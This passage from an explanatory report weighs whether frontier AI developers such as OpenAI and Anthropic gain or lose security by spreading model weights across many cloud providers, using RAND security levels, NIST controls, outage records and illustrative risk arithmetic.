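# Using several cloud providers as a security measure for frontier AI developers

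## How frontier AI developers came to use several cloud providers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rent most of their computing capacity from cloud providers, which are companies that own data centres. The largest providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Smaller ones, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, specialise in renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. OpenAI began with a single cloud provider and had agreements with at least five suppliers by late 2026. Anthropic began with very few and had agreements with about ten by then.

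People disagree about whether using several cloud providers makes a developer more secure. Some argue that it does, because the developer can leave a provider that an attacker has compromised and doesn't depend entirely on one supplier's staff or commercial interests. Others argue that every provider holding a copy of the model is another place to steal it from. Judging between these views requires knowing what there is to steal and how much of it a provider can access.

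### Model weights

A large language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds text to the model, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. The software around them is short by comparison, and much of it is common knowledge in the field, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. The file for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

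Anyone who copies that file avoids the cost of developing the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. When customers use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, the developer can filter their requests and close their accounts, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. A modest amount of further training can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. According to CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed hackers, or insiders with access to its systems, could obtain information about its models.

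A model's weights have to be where the computing happens. To produce each word of an answer, the chips multiply a numerical form of the text so far by the weights, which must be in the chips' own memory. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the developer splits it across many, and runs many copies of the whole model to serve its customers. Training also requires the weights to be on the chips, because the chips keep updating them. A developer can encrypt the weights for storage and transfer, but ordinary AI chips work on the decrypted numbers. One site may hold both finished models and their successors still in training. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, described an Amazon cluster that Anthropic used mostly to serve customers, switching some of the chips to training in the evening.

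### Three meanings of "more secure"

Security specialists distinguish three aims in protecting model weights. Confidentiality means nobody steals them. Integrity means nobody tampers with them, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour. Availability means the developer can use them when it needs to.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. Suppose a developer that keeps its weights with one provider places a second copy with another. Availability improves, because the model keeps running if a fire, a software fault or a commercial dispute makes the first provider unavailable. Confidentiality gets worse unless something else changes, because a thief now has two places to try and needs to succeed at only one. Integrity could get better or worse, because the developer can check one copy against the other but an attacker has a second copy to tamper with. Two people who disagree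 about whether several providers are "more secure" may therefore both be right if they have different aims in mind.

The attack surface is all the people, systems and places through which an attacker could reach the weights. Adding a provider nearly always enlarges it. How much that matters depends on how well the provider guards its part and whether attackers would have found an easier way in anyway.

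The usual scale for protection against theft comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against professional hackers who look for easy targets and invest little in any one of them. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against the standard operations of the leading state cyber agencies. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps a thousand people and a billion dollars behind a single attempt. The levels don't measure availability, so a data centre at SL4 could still lose power for a week.

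### What a provider controls

In an ordinary cloud arrangement, the provider controls the building and who may enter it. It owns the host machines, runs the network between them, and maintains the low-level software that starts them and keeps customers' work separate. It also holds administrative accounts that can create, reset or suspend a customer's access, and keeps many of the logs that would show an intrusion. The developer controls its own programs, its staff's permissions, which models go to which site, and usually the encryption keys, although it may keep those in a service that the provider operates. A provider insider is an employee, contractor or executive of the provider who can reach the machines that hold the weights.

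A single site can involve more companies than this division suggests. One example is River Bend, a data centre in Louisiana meant for Anthropic. Citing the Financial Times, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing the site, and that Google guarantees the leases of sites that house its chips. An investment vehicle led by the private investment firm Apollo agreed to buy the chips, which Anthropic will lease. Only some of these firms will have people near the machines, but "its own data centre" is still a loose description of such a site, and someone has to establish what each party can access.

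### From one cloud to many

In 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2024 OpenAI added capacity from Oracle as an extension of Microsoft's cloud, and in January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity. That month OpenAI also announced Stargate, a $500 billion building plan. It expects to share the costs with Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (CNA). OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave in March, and by the summer it listed Google's cloud among the companies that process its customers' data. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, and within a week OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

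Anthropic never had an exclusive provider of this kind. It used Google's cloud early on and made Amazon its main provider in 2023. By October 2025, when it published *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic was using Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It signed with Microsoft that November. About the same time, it commissioned sites in Texas and New York from Fluidstack, a young British cloud company. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* called these sites the developer's first major attempt at custom infrastructure.

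Anthropic began signing deals faster in 2026, when demand for Claude took it by surprise and it "scrambled" for capacity (The Information, *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*). In May it took over the full capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary makes the rival model Grok. In August it signed with Nscale and with Volta, a cloud company that was a week old (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). By the start of September it had signed with Lambda, and later that month it widened an agreement with Akamai. The Akamai deal is for work on general-purpose processors (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*), which need not involve the weights.

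A cloud provider may also come to hold a model by selling access to it. Anthropic sells Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Whether a marketplace sale puts the weights on the provider's machines depends on who runs the model. Some models also have no secret weights to protect. The OpenAI models that Amazon was selling in November 2025, for example, were open-weight, so anyone could download them.

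### The main suppliers in late 2026

The public record is much fuller for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus (a form S-1, filed on 26 October) that named its large computing agreements. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has put off its listing, so its rows rest on scattered announcements, several of them a year old or more, and may leave suppliers out. In the table, "Dedicated" means that a site, or all its capacity, serves one developer, whether or not that developer runs it. "Not stated" means that the row's sources, which are company statements and reports on the prospectus, leave open whether other customers share the site.

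| Developer | Supplier | Chips | Shared or dedicated site | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (AWS) | Trainium, among others | Not stated; includes Project Rainier, a cluster across three states | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware; Albergotti |
| Anthropic | Google Cloud | TPUs | Not stated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Broadcom (chip leases), with site developers such as Hut 8 | TPUs | Dedicated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware; Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |
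| Anthropic | Fluidstack | Not stated | Dedicated, in Texas and New York | Company statement, via Liberal.gr |
| Anthropic | Microsoft (Azure) | Nvidia GPUs | Not stated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Dedicated at Colossus 1; not stated for later capacity | Prospectus and company statement, via IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not stated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware |
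| Anthropic | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | Not stated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | AMD | AMD Instinct MI450, from 2027 | Not stated | Prospectus, via Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure) | Nvidia GPUs | Not stated | Microsoft and OpenAI statements, to October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle (Stargate) | Nvidia GB200 | Dedicated at Abilene, Texas | OpenAI statements, 2025 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs | Not stated | CoreWeave statement, March 2025 |
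| OpenAI | Amazon (AWS) | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Clusters built for OpenAI; not stated whether others share the buildings | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Google Cloud | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's list of data processors, 2025 |

Two of these entries may change. *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* (TNOnline), citing an amended prospectus of 10 November, reports that Lambda failed to secure a building in time for most of the capacity it had promised, and that either side may now cancel that part, though Anthropic has no present plan to. OpenAI's dealings with Google may soon expand. According to *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* (Mint), a person close to the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, but the terms are not yet final.

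Anthropic plans to add to the dedicated rows. Under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies are building about a dozen data centres across North America and will run them to Anthropic's specifications, while Anthropic leases the chips itself.

### The reasons the companies give

Frontier AI developers use several cloud providers mainly because they are short of computing capacity and take chips from any provider that has them. OpenAI cited "unprecedented demand" for computing power when it announced its agreement with Amazon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the need for "massive, reliable compute". Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity.

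Developers also cite price as a motive. OpenAI listed it among the advantages of AWS, and Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce spending on rented cloud capacity. The saving could be large, according to two estimates reported by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The Financial Times estimated that Anthropic's directly leased chips will cost about $7 billion a year per gigawatt. Evercore ISI, the research arm of an investment bank, estimated that a gigawatt of capacity from SpaceX costs about $30 billion a year. Comparing the two figures overstates the saving, because only the SpaceX figure includes the building and electricity.

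In its April announcement of more TPU capacity, Anthropic (2026) also said that a range of hardware lets it match each workload to the chips that suit it best, and that this diversity brings better performance and "greater resilience for customers who depend on Claude for critical work". It told investors that its software treats all its capacity as one pool and sends work wherever it is most productive. According to UA.News's summary of the prospectus in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, this lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Anthropic Direct is supposed to loosen the company's ties to suppliers that also compete with it. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for selling through three clouds: their sales forces reach customers that it could not easily reach by itself.

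Resilience and independence from a single supplier are security reasons in one of the three senses, availability. Neither OpenAI's announcement of the Amazon agreement nor Anthropic's two announcements about Google's chips give protection against theft as a reason. OpenAI comes closest when it lists "security" with price, performance and scale as a benefit of AWS, but a developer that used only AWS could say the same. Anthropic warned of theft as a business risk in the prospectus, but press accounts of its case for using many suppliers mention cost, flexibility and dependence.

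The announcements' silence about theft is little evidence of what the companies considered, because these texts were written for customers and investors. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in Mint, observed that Anthropic's mix of chips is not new and that the company now pitches it as a core advantage. Either company may have weighed the risk of theft in private or written about it elsewhere. The announcements do show that both had strong reasons to add providers regardless of the effect on confidentiality, so their decision to add them is poor evidence that using several providers better protects weights from theft.

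## The case that several providers make a developer safer

Security researchers first argued that several suppliers are safer than one when discussing Microsoft Windows. People now apply the same reasoning to AI developers: if everything depends on one supplier, one flaw or bad decision can bring everything down.

### The monoculture argument

A monoculture in farming is a large area of a single crop variety, where a disease that kills one plant can kill them all. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to computers a few weeks after the Blaster worm had spread through Windows machines around the world. Most computers ran Windows and shared the same flaws, so one piece of malicious software could disable them together, and each infected machine could then attack others. The paper also argued that the monoculture persisted because customers found Microsoft's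 products hard to leave. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg replied to Geer that any popular system draws attackers, and that Macintosh users regularly had viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was larger. He was right that a second operating system is not necessarily harder to attack. But Geer's claim was about how many computers fall to the same attack, and it can hold even if every system is equally weak.

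For AI developers, the argument that using varied systems limits the damage from an attack applies to disruption but not to theft. A worm that infects half the world's computers does much less damage than one that infects them all, but a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights.

Diversity doesn't always require more suppliers. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomize where code was placed in memory, so an attack written for one computer would often fail on another. Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), but customers got this protection without leaving Microsoft. An AI developer can likewise get some variety from a single cloud provider such as Amazon, which rents out both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

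*Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) weighs the benefits of diversity against its costs by modelling a company deciding how varied its software should be. Using the same software everywhere makes the company's computers compatible but gives them the same flaws, so they tend to fail together. Repairs then take longer because many machines are waiting at once. The company can spend money on preventing attacks, varying its software or repairing machines faster. Diversification is worthwhile only under some conditions, but a company that considers only compatibility will standardise too much. The paper measures losses in downtime, so its result supports diversity as a way to protect availability but doesn't cover theft.

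In May 2024 Senators Eric Schmitt and Ron Wyden made a similar argument about the US government's own suppliers. They objected to a Pentagon plan to move the whole department to a more expensive Microsoft licence that included security software. A year earlier, hackers linked to China had broken into US officials' email accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The senators wanted the Pentagon to buy from several vendors, which they expected to lower costs and increase competition as well as improve security.

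### What the extra providers are supposed to do

For AI developers, the argument has three parts. The first is that a developer already working with several providers can move its models off one that attackers have compromised and keep serving customers during the move. This protects availability, but it protects confidentiality only from then on, because the developer cannot take back weights that the attackers have already copied.

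Supporters also claim that if one provider installs a faulty update, or one of its employees sabotages the machines, the developer loses only the part of its service that runs there. This mainly protects availability. It can also help protect integrity, because the developer can compare copies across providers, but it does not protect confidentiality.

The remaining claim is that using several providers reduces coercive leverage, a supplier's power to extract concessions by threatening to withhold something the developer cannot quickly replace. A developer with alternatives can refuse a price rise or survive a cut-off, which again improves availability. Confidentiality may also improve indirectly, because a developer that can credibly threaten to leave is better placed to demand inspections or stronger protection against the provider's own staff. These benefits are small if one government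 can give orders to all the providers.

### What NIST recommends

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security measures called SP 800-53, and three of its entries concern diversity:

- **Supplier diversity (PL-8(2)).** An organisation gets the defences at different points in its systems from different suppliers. NIST's example is software that detects malicious code. Vendors update their products at different times, so an organisation that uses several is more likely to have one that recognises a new virus.
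- **Diverse supply base (SR-3(1)).** An organisation buys chosen components and services from a range of sources. Adversaries then find its supply chain harder to identify and target, and trouble at one supplier does less harm.
- **Heterogeneity (SC-29).** An organisation builds a system from varied technologies, so that a method that works against one component is less likely to work against another. NIST says this protects against "common mode failures", including those that attackers cause through the supply chain.

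NIST lets each organisation decide which parts of its systems these measures should cover, and none of the three is in the standard baselines for US federal systems.

These entries support the case for several suppliers in general, but NIST's virus example works differently from renting several clouds. Different virus scanners can be placed in sequence, which makes theft harder because an intruder has to get past all of them. When several clouds each hold the full model, an intruder can choose which one to attack, so using several mostly helps the developer stay in operation.

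Another entry in the catalogue, "information fragmentation" (SI-23), deals directly with theft. NIST suggests splitting valuable information across several systems, rather than copying it, so that a thief has to do more work and is more likely to be caught. A developer could in principle give each provider only part of a model. But each word of an answer draws on weights from throughout the model, so the providers would have to pass data back and forth for every word. NIST notes that fragmentation affects how quickly an organisation can get at its information.

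NIST also cautions, in its entry on heterogeneity, that diversity may add complexity and management work that "could ultimately lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations". Anthropic, for example, reported that three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One of them, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPUs, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Anthropic was running Claude on three families of chips, and it said the faults were harder to diagnose because the symptoms differed between platforms. These faults exposed no weights, but an error in the settings that control who may read the weights could be just as hard to spot, and a developer with ten suppliers has more such settings to check.

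### The arithmetic of losing every provider

If providers fail independently of one another, each added provider sharply reduces the risk of a total outage. If each provider has a chance *p* of being down at a critical moment, the chance that all *n* are down together is *p*ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, an illustrative figure that is much worse than the real record of the large clouds. The chance that three providers are all down is then 0.05³, or one in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for a single provider.

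The result changes if some of the risk is common-cause, meaning that one flaw or event takes down every provider at once. If a tenth of each provider's 5 per cent risk is common-cause, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a shared event stops all three, and each provider also has a 4.5 per cent chance of failing on its own. Three simultaneous but separate failures add only about 0.009 per cent (0.045 × 0.045 × 0.045). The chance of losing all three is therefore about 0.51 per cent, roughly forty times the figure for independent failures.

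| Number of providers | Chance that all are down, if failures are independent | Chance that all are down, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Even with the shared risk, three providers make a total outage about ten times less likely than one does. Most of that gain comes from the second provider. A fourth lowers the remaining risk by less than 2 per cent of its value, because extra providers don't protect against an event that hits them all. Halving the shared risk would cut the risk of a total outage with three providers from 0.51 to about 0.26 per cent. On these numbers, a developer that already has three providers gains more from making them less alike than from adding a fourth.

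The formula fits deliberate attacks less well than accidents. Two clouds are unlikely to suffer unrelated power cuts in the same hour, but someone who wants to shut down Claude or ChatGPT can choose to attack several providers at once.

A developer can also be in serious trouble when only some of its providers are down. If it has three equal providers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being down, the chance that at least one is down is about 14 per cent, and the developer then loses at least a third of its capacity. Its average loss is 5 per cent however many providers it has. Spreading the work makes total outages rarer and partial ones more frequent, which is usually worthwhile if the remaining providers have spare capacity. Anthropic has been short of capacity, so it may have little to spare. In April 2026 it still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner,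 so losing Amazon would probably hurt it more than losing a newer supplier.

### What the providers have in common

The shared tenth in the example is a guess. The true share depends on how much the providers' systems overlap, and they have a lot in common. Most providers rent out Nvidia GPUs, which use Nvidia's drivers. Their main processors come from a few designers, and the small controllers that let staff restart a server remotely often run firmware from a few companies. Linux is the usual operating system, and many clouds use Kubernetes, a free program that distributes work among machines.

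Flaws in these components have affected several clouds at once. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design that could let one program read another's data from memory. They affected chips from several makers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had to patch their clouds. A more recent example is specific to AI. Cloud providers commonly run customers' programs in containers, which are packages meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, and the Nvidia Container Toolkit gives those programs access to the GPU. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take control of the host machine. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, cited this flaw as evidence that problems in popular software can affect customers whichever cloud they use.

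Cloud providers can even have similar flaws in software they wrote separately. The Atlantic Council pointed to research in which independently developed services had similar weaknesses because their makers had built on the same open-source code or followed the same design patterns. It also found no mechanism for identifying such flaws across providers, so a developer with five providers may learn of a problem at one and not know that the other four have it too.

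The variety a developer gets depends on what it rents as well as how many firms it rents from. The agreements that OpenAI first announced with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon all involved Nvidia GPUs, so a flaw in Nvidia's software could affect all four. Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium alongside Nvidia's chips, which gives it more protection against such a flaw, though the TPU and Trainium servers may still share processors, firmware or Linux with the Nvidia servers. This mix also lets Anthropic run Claude on more than one type of machine. NIST recommends this kind of portability (SC-27) so that an organisation can move essential work when one platform is under attack.

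The developer's own software is another component shared across clouds. If the same program directs requests to every cloud, or the same team pushes each update to all of them, a mistake in that program or update can stop the service everywhere even though every provider is working normally.

### What outages have done to Claude and ChatGPT

The large cloud outages of 2025 offer a partial test of the argument. On 12 June 2025, Google introduced a faulty policy change that crashed part of its cloud's control software in regions around the world. Some users could not log in to ChatGPT, although OpenAI ran most of its models elsewhere. Spreading work over several Google regions would have given a company little protection, because the fault reached them all, but a second provider could have helped.

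The clearest support for the argument comes from 20 October 2025, when a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted AWS in northern Virginia. Thousands of online services had trouble for much of the day. CNBC reported that week that the outage had not affected Claude, and credited Anthropic's use of several clouds. Supporters would predict this, but one press account doesn't show how much computing work Anthropic had to move, or whether Claude depended on the affected region at all.

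A month later, on 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic to a large share of the world's sites and screens out attacks. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. Having several sources of computing power did not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because both relied on Cloudflare, a company outside their cloud agreements, to connect users to their models.

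The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September. Microsoft's Azure cloud was also having outages, and dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reported speculation that Azure had contributed. PTI's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude face outages; AWS also hit* noted apparent trouble at Amazon too, based on reports to the tracking site Downdetector. Anthropic said it had identified the cause of the errors in three Claude models, and OpenAI said it had applied a fix, but neither company blamed a provider in these statements.

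Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* reported that complaints in the United States that day peaked at nearly 38,000 for ChatGPT, 1,417 for Claude and about 435 for Google's Gemini. These figures are weak evidence of a common failure, because they partly reflect how many people use each service and because users can blame the wrong company. A shared component may have failed, but the faults may also have been unrelated, or people who could not use ChatGPT may have turned to its rivals and overloaded them.

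*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the many organisations affected by Microsoft's global outage in November 2026, along with police departments, schools and governments. Both companies had other providers by then, so having alternatives did not protect them entirely, though they may have lost less than they would have with Microsoft alone. Haranas also found that software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused more of the year's major incidents than cyberattacks did. The outages are therefore better evidence about accidents than about the hostile software that worried Geer.

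Claude had a different kind of failure on 23 November. Requests to at least five of its models began to return errors at 09:50 UTC, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic announced within eight minutes that it had found the cause and ten minutes later that it had deployed a fix, and the tracker recorded a return to normal after 78 minutes. Anthropic did not name the cause in its updates. The simultaneous errors across models and the quick fix are consistent with a fault in the company's own systems, which another cloud provider would not have prevented.

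## The case that each added provider widens the attack surface

The argument against using several cloud providers is that a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If five providers each hold a copy, the weights stay secret only while all five keep attackers out.

### The arithmetic of theft

If a thief has a chance *p* of stealing the weights from any one provider in a given year, and success at one provider does not change the chance of success at another, then the chance that all *n* providers avoid a theft that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent, that chance is 2 per cent with one provider, 5.9 per cent with three and 9.6 per cent with five. The 2 per cent is only illustrative, because such thefts are too rare, or companies disclose them too rarely, for anyone to measure the real figure.

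If the risk of theft at each provider is small, each new provider adds almost as much to the total risk as the one before it. A developer that goes from three providers to ten therefore roughly triples its risk of theft, while gaining little extra protection against a total outage.

The formula probably overstates the increase, because some ways of stealing a model don't involve a provider. An attacker can trick one of the developer's own engineers into handing over a password no matter how many clouds the developer rents. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that, with one provider, three quarters of the risk comes from the developer's own staff and systems and one quarter from the provider.

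| Number of providers | Chance of a theft in a year, if all the risk lies with providers | Chance of a theft in a year, if most of the risk lies with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.3% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Flaws that the providers share have a similar effect. If a fault in Nvidia's software would let a thief into all five clouds, it would also have let the thief into the first, so the other four don't add to that risk. This overlap weakens both the case for using several providers and the case against it.

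The formula also applies only if thieves try every provider. A criminal gang able to make only one attempt would pick the weakest provider, and if all five were equally secure, its chance of success would still be 2 per cent. A state intelligence agency has the resources to try all five.

### When a change of providers lowers the risk

Providers differ in how well they guard the weights. If a developer moves its weights from one provider with a 5 per cent yearly risk of theft to two with a 1 per cent risk each, its total yearly risk falls to about 2 per cent. With five such providers the risk would be 4.9 per cent, still slightly lower than at the start, but a sixth would raise it to 5.9 per cent.

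The improvement comes entirely from leaving the weak provider. Moving to only one of the better providers would have cut the risk to 1 per cent, and adding the second raises it again. The developer also needs to make sure that the old provider's copy is deleted. If the 5 per cent provider keeps a copy after the move to the other two, the total risk is 6.9 per cent, which is higher than before the move.

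The risk rises most when a developer with a strong provider adds a weak one. If the first provider carries a 1 per cent chance of theft and the second a 10 per cent chance, the developer's overall chance of theft is 10.9 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from the second provider, so spending more on security at the first would hardly help.

A developer can't look up these percentages and would have to estimate them from audits, tests and each provider's record. OpenAI and Anthropic add providers mainly because they are short of chips, and that is no reason to expect each new provider to be safer than the last.

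### RAND's advice on copies and access

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that defined the five security levels, is the main source for the view that copies should be few. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems. This advice already appears at SL2, the second-lowest level, because many other protections depend on it. For example, a developer cannot monitor who reads a copy it has lost track of.

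At SL3, which is meant to protect against insiders, the developer also reduces the number of people with authorised access to the weights. The remaining people work through software that makes copying difficult, and the weights are stored on dedicated machines. These measures also help against outsiders, who often get in by taking over an employee's account or laptop. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail."

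A developer with five providers can follow some of this advice, because RAND counts systems rather than companies, and five closely watched clusters could be a "limited number". But every provider brings technicians and administrators whom the developer neither hired nor vetted, which makes it harder to reduce the number of people near the weights. Under the SL3 benchmark, the security of the supply chain should also match the developer's own, including for the air conditioning.

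RAND also lists 38 ways of stealing weights, many of which can go through a supplier. An attacker can compromise services or equipment that the developer uses, or a vendor that holds its information. They can also look for an additional, less secure copy of the weights to avoid the main defences. They can bribe or blackmail a provider's employees, or get someone hired there, just as they could at the developer. The experts disagreed much more about the feasibility of attacks through suppliers and people than about ordinary hacking, so it is uncertain how much of the total risk comes from providers.

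RAND considered only theft in giving this advice, so it did not weigh the benefit of fewer copies against the harm from outages. It also does not advise against using clouds in general. At SL1, it notes that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern cloud providers. A developer that left Amazon or Google for its own building would have to recreate those protections.

### What the strictest standard asks of each site

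Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach the highest of RAND's security levels by 2028 or 2029. It is a first draft of requirements for that level, and it covers only the measures that take years to prepare. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and the security chief of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's suppliers, contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

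The draft confines the weights of the most sensitive models to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. It allows a developer to have enclaves at several sites but prohibits direct network links between them. Large data transfers between enclaves must use encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

The buildings have to follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for places where staff handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. Shielding stops electronic signals from leaking, and people enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. A technician from a chip supplier would need an escort throughout the visit, and the staff would log everything the technician did.

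To secure its supply chain, the developer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and continuously assesses them all against the same baseline. Its contracts also bind subcontractors to its security terms, and it looks into its suppliers' own suppliers, several steps back. This would be a lot of work for a single site such as River Bend in Louisiana, where one company develops the building and another buys the chips.

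The draft sets no maximum number of providers, but a developer has to meet these requirements again at every site that holds the weights, and construction and hardware take years to arrange. Few of the sites that OpenAI and Anthropic have added in a hurry are likely to qualify. The draft's secure network also has no outside connection and is meant for training and internal use, which excludes the clouds that serve customers. A developer could still combine the two approaches by keeping its most dangerous unreleased models in one or two enclaves and serving customers with less sensitive models from many clouds.

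Thiergart and colleagues do want supplier diversity in some places. They ask for several sources of critical components where the market allows it, so that losing one supplier doesn't stop the work. They also require each network link between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. The extra supplier makes theft harder here because an intruder has to get past both devices, as with NIST's virus scanners.

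### The work of running several clouds

Each cloud has its own way of identifying users, granting permissions and recording what people do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) described the resulting problems in *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024), one of ten information sheets on cloud security. NSA issued this sheet alone, but issued six of the ten jointly with CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

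The sheet warns about permissions in particular. If a developer wants its engineers to be able to restart a model but not copy its weights, it has to write that rule separately in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's systems, which define roles and resources differently. With many such rules, an overly permissive setting on one cloud can go unnoticed.

Monitoring is also harder, because an intruder who moves from one cloud to another leaves part of the trail in each set of logs, and the security team has to combine them. Staff also tend to specialise. If one team knows only Google's cloud and another only Amazon's, the settings on the two can diverge without anyone comparing them.

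The NSA recommends describing cloud settings in code and applying them to every cloud from one place, collecting all logs centrally, and giving users the same access everywhere. It adds that an outside login service covering several clouds can become a single point of failure for all the accounts. Any tool that can change settings on every cloud creates the same risk, since an attacker who takes it over may reach every copy of the weights. Running separate systems for each cloud avoids creating such a valuable target, but they are easier to misconfigure.

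The sheet also tells organisations to avoid depending on a single vendor and to keep backups in more than one cloud, so that they can recover if a provider suffers an outage or a destructive attack. This is sensible advice for ordinary business data, because losing the data is often as bad as having it stolen. An extra copy of frontier weights is more dangerous, so a developer might prefer to keep an encrypted backup under its own control.

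The best-known figures on breach costs come from IBM, which sells security products and so has an interest in alarming numbers. Its 2026 report, produced with the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches of data stored in multiple locations took an average of 256 days to identify and contain, compared with 247 days for all breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI, Helping Push the Average Cost of a Data* (2026) puts the average cost at $5.39 million for data spread across an organisation's own premises and private and public clouds, $5.38 million for data in public clouds, and $4.56 million for data kept on premises.

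These numbers barely support the objection. Breaches of spread-out data cost only $10,000 more each than breaches of data in public clouds, and the category refers to a mix of on-premises systems and clouds rather than several cloud providers. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the figures can't show whether using several environments makes one more likely. At most, they suggest that breaches of scattered data take slightly longer to investigate. IBM's findings on causes are more relevant. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists cloud misconfigurations among the frequent root causes of breaches involving AI models and applications, and NSA warns that misconfigurations are a danger of running several clouds.

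### Uneven security among GPU clouds

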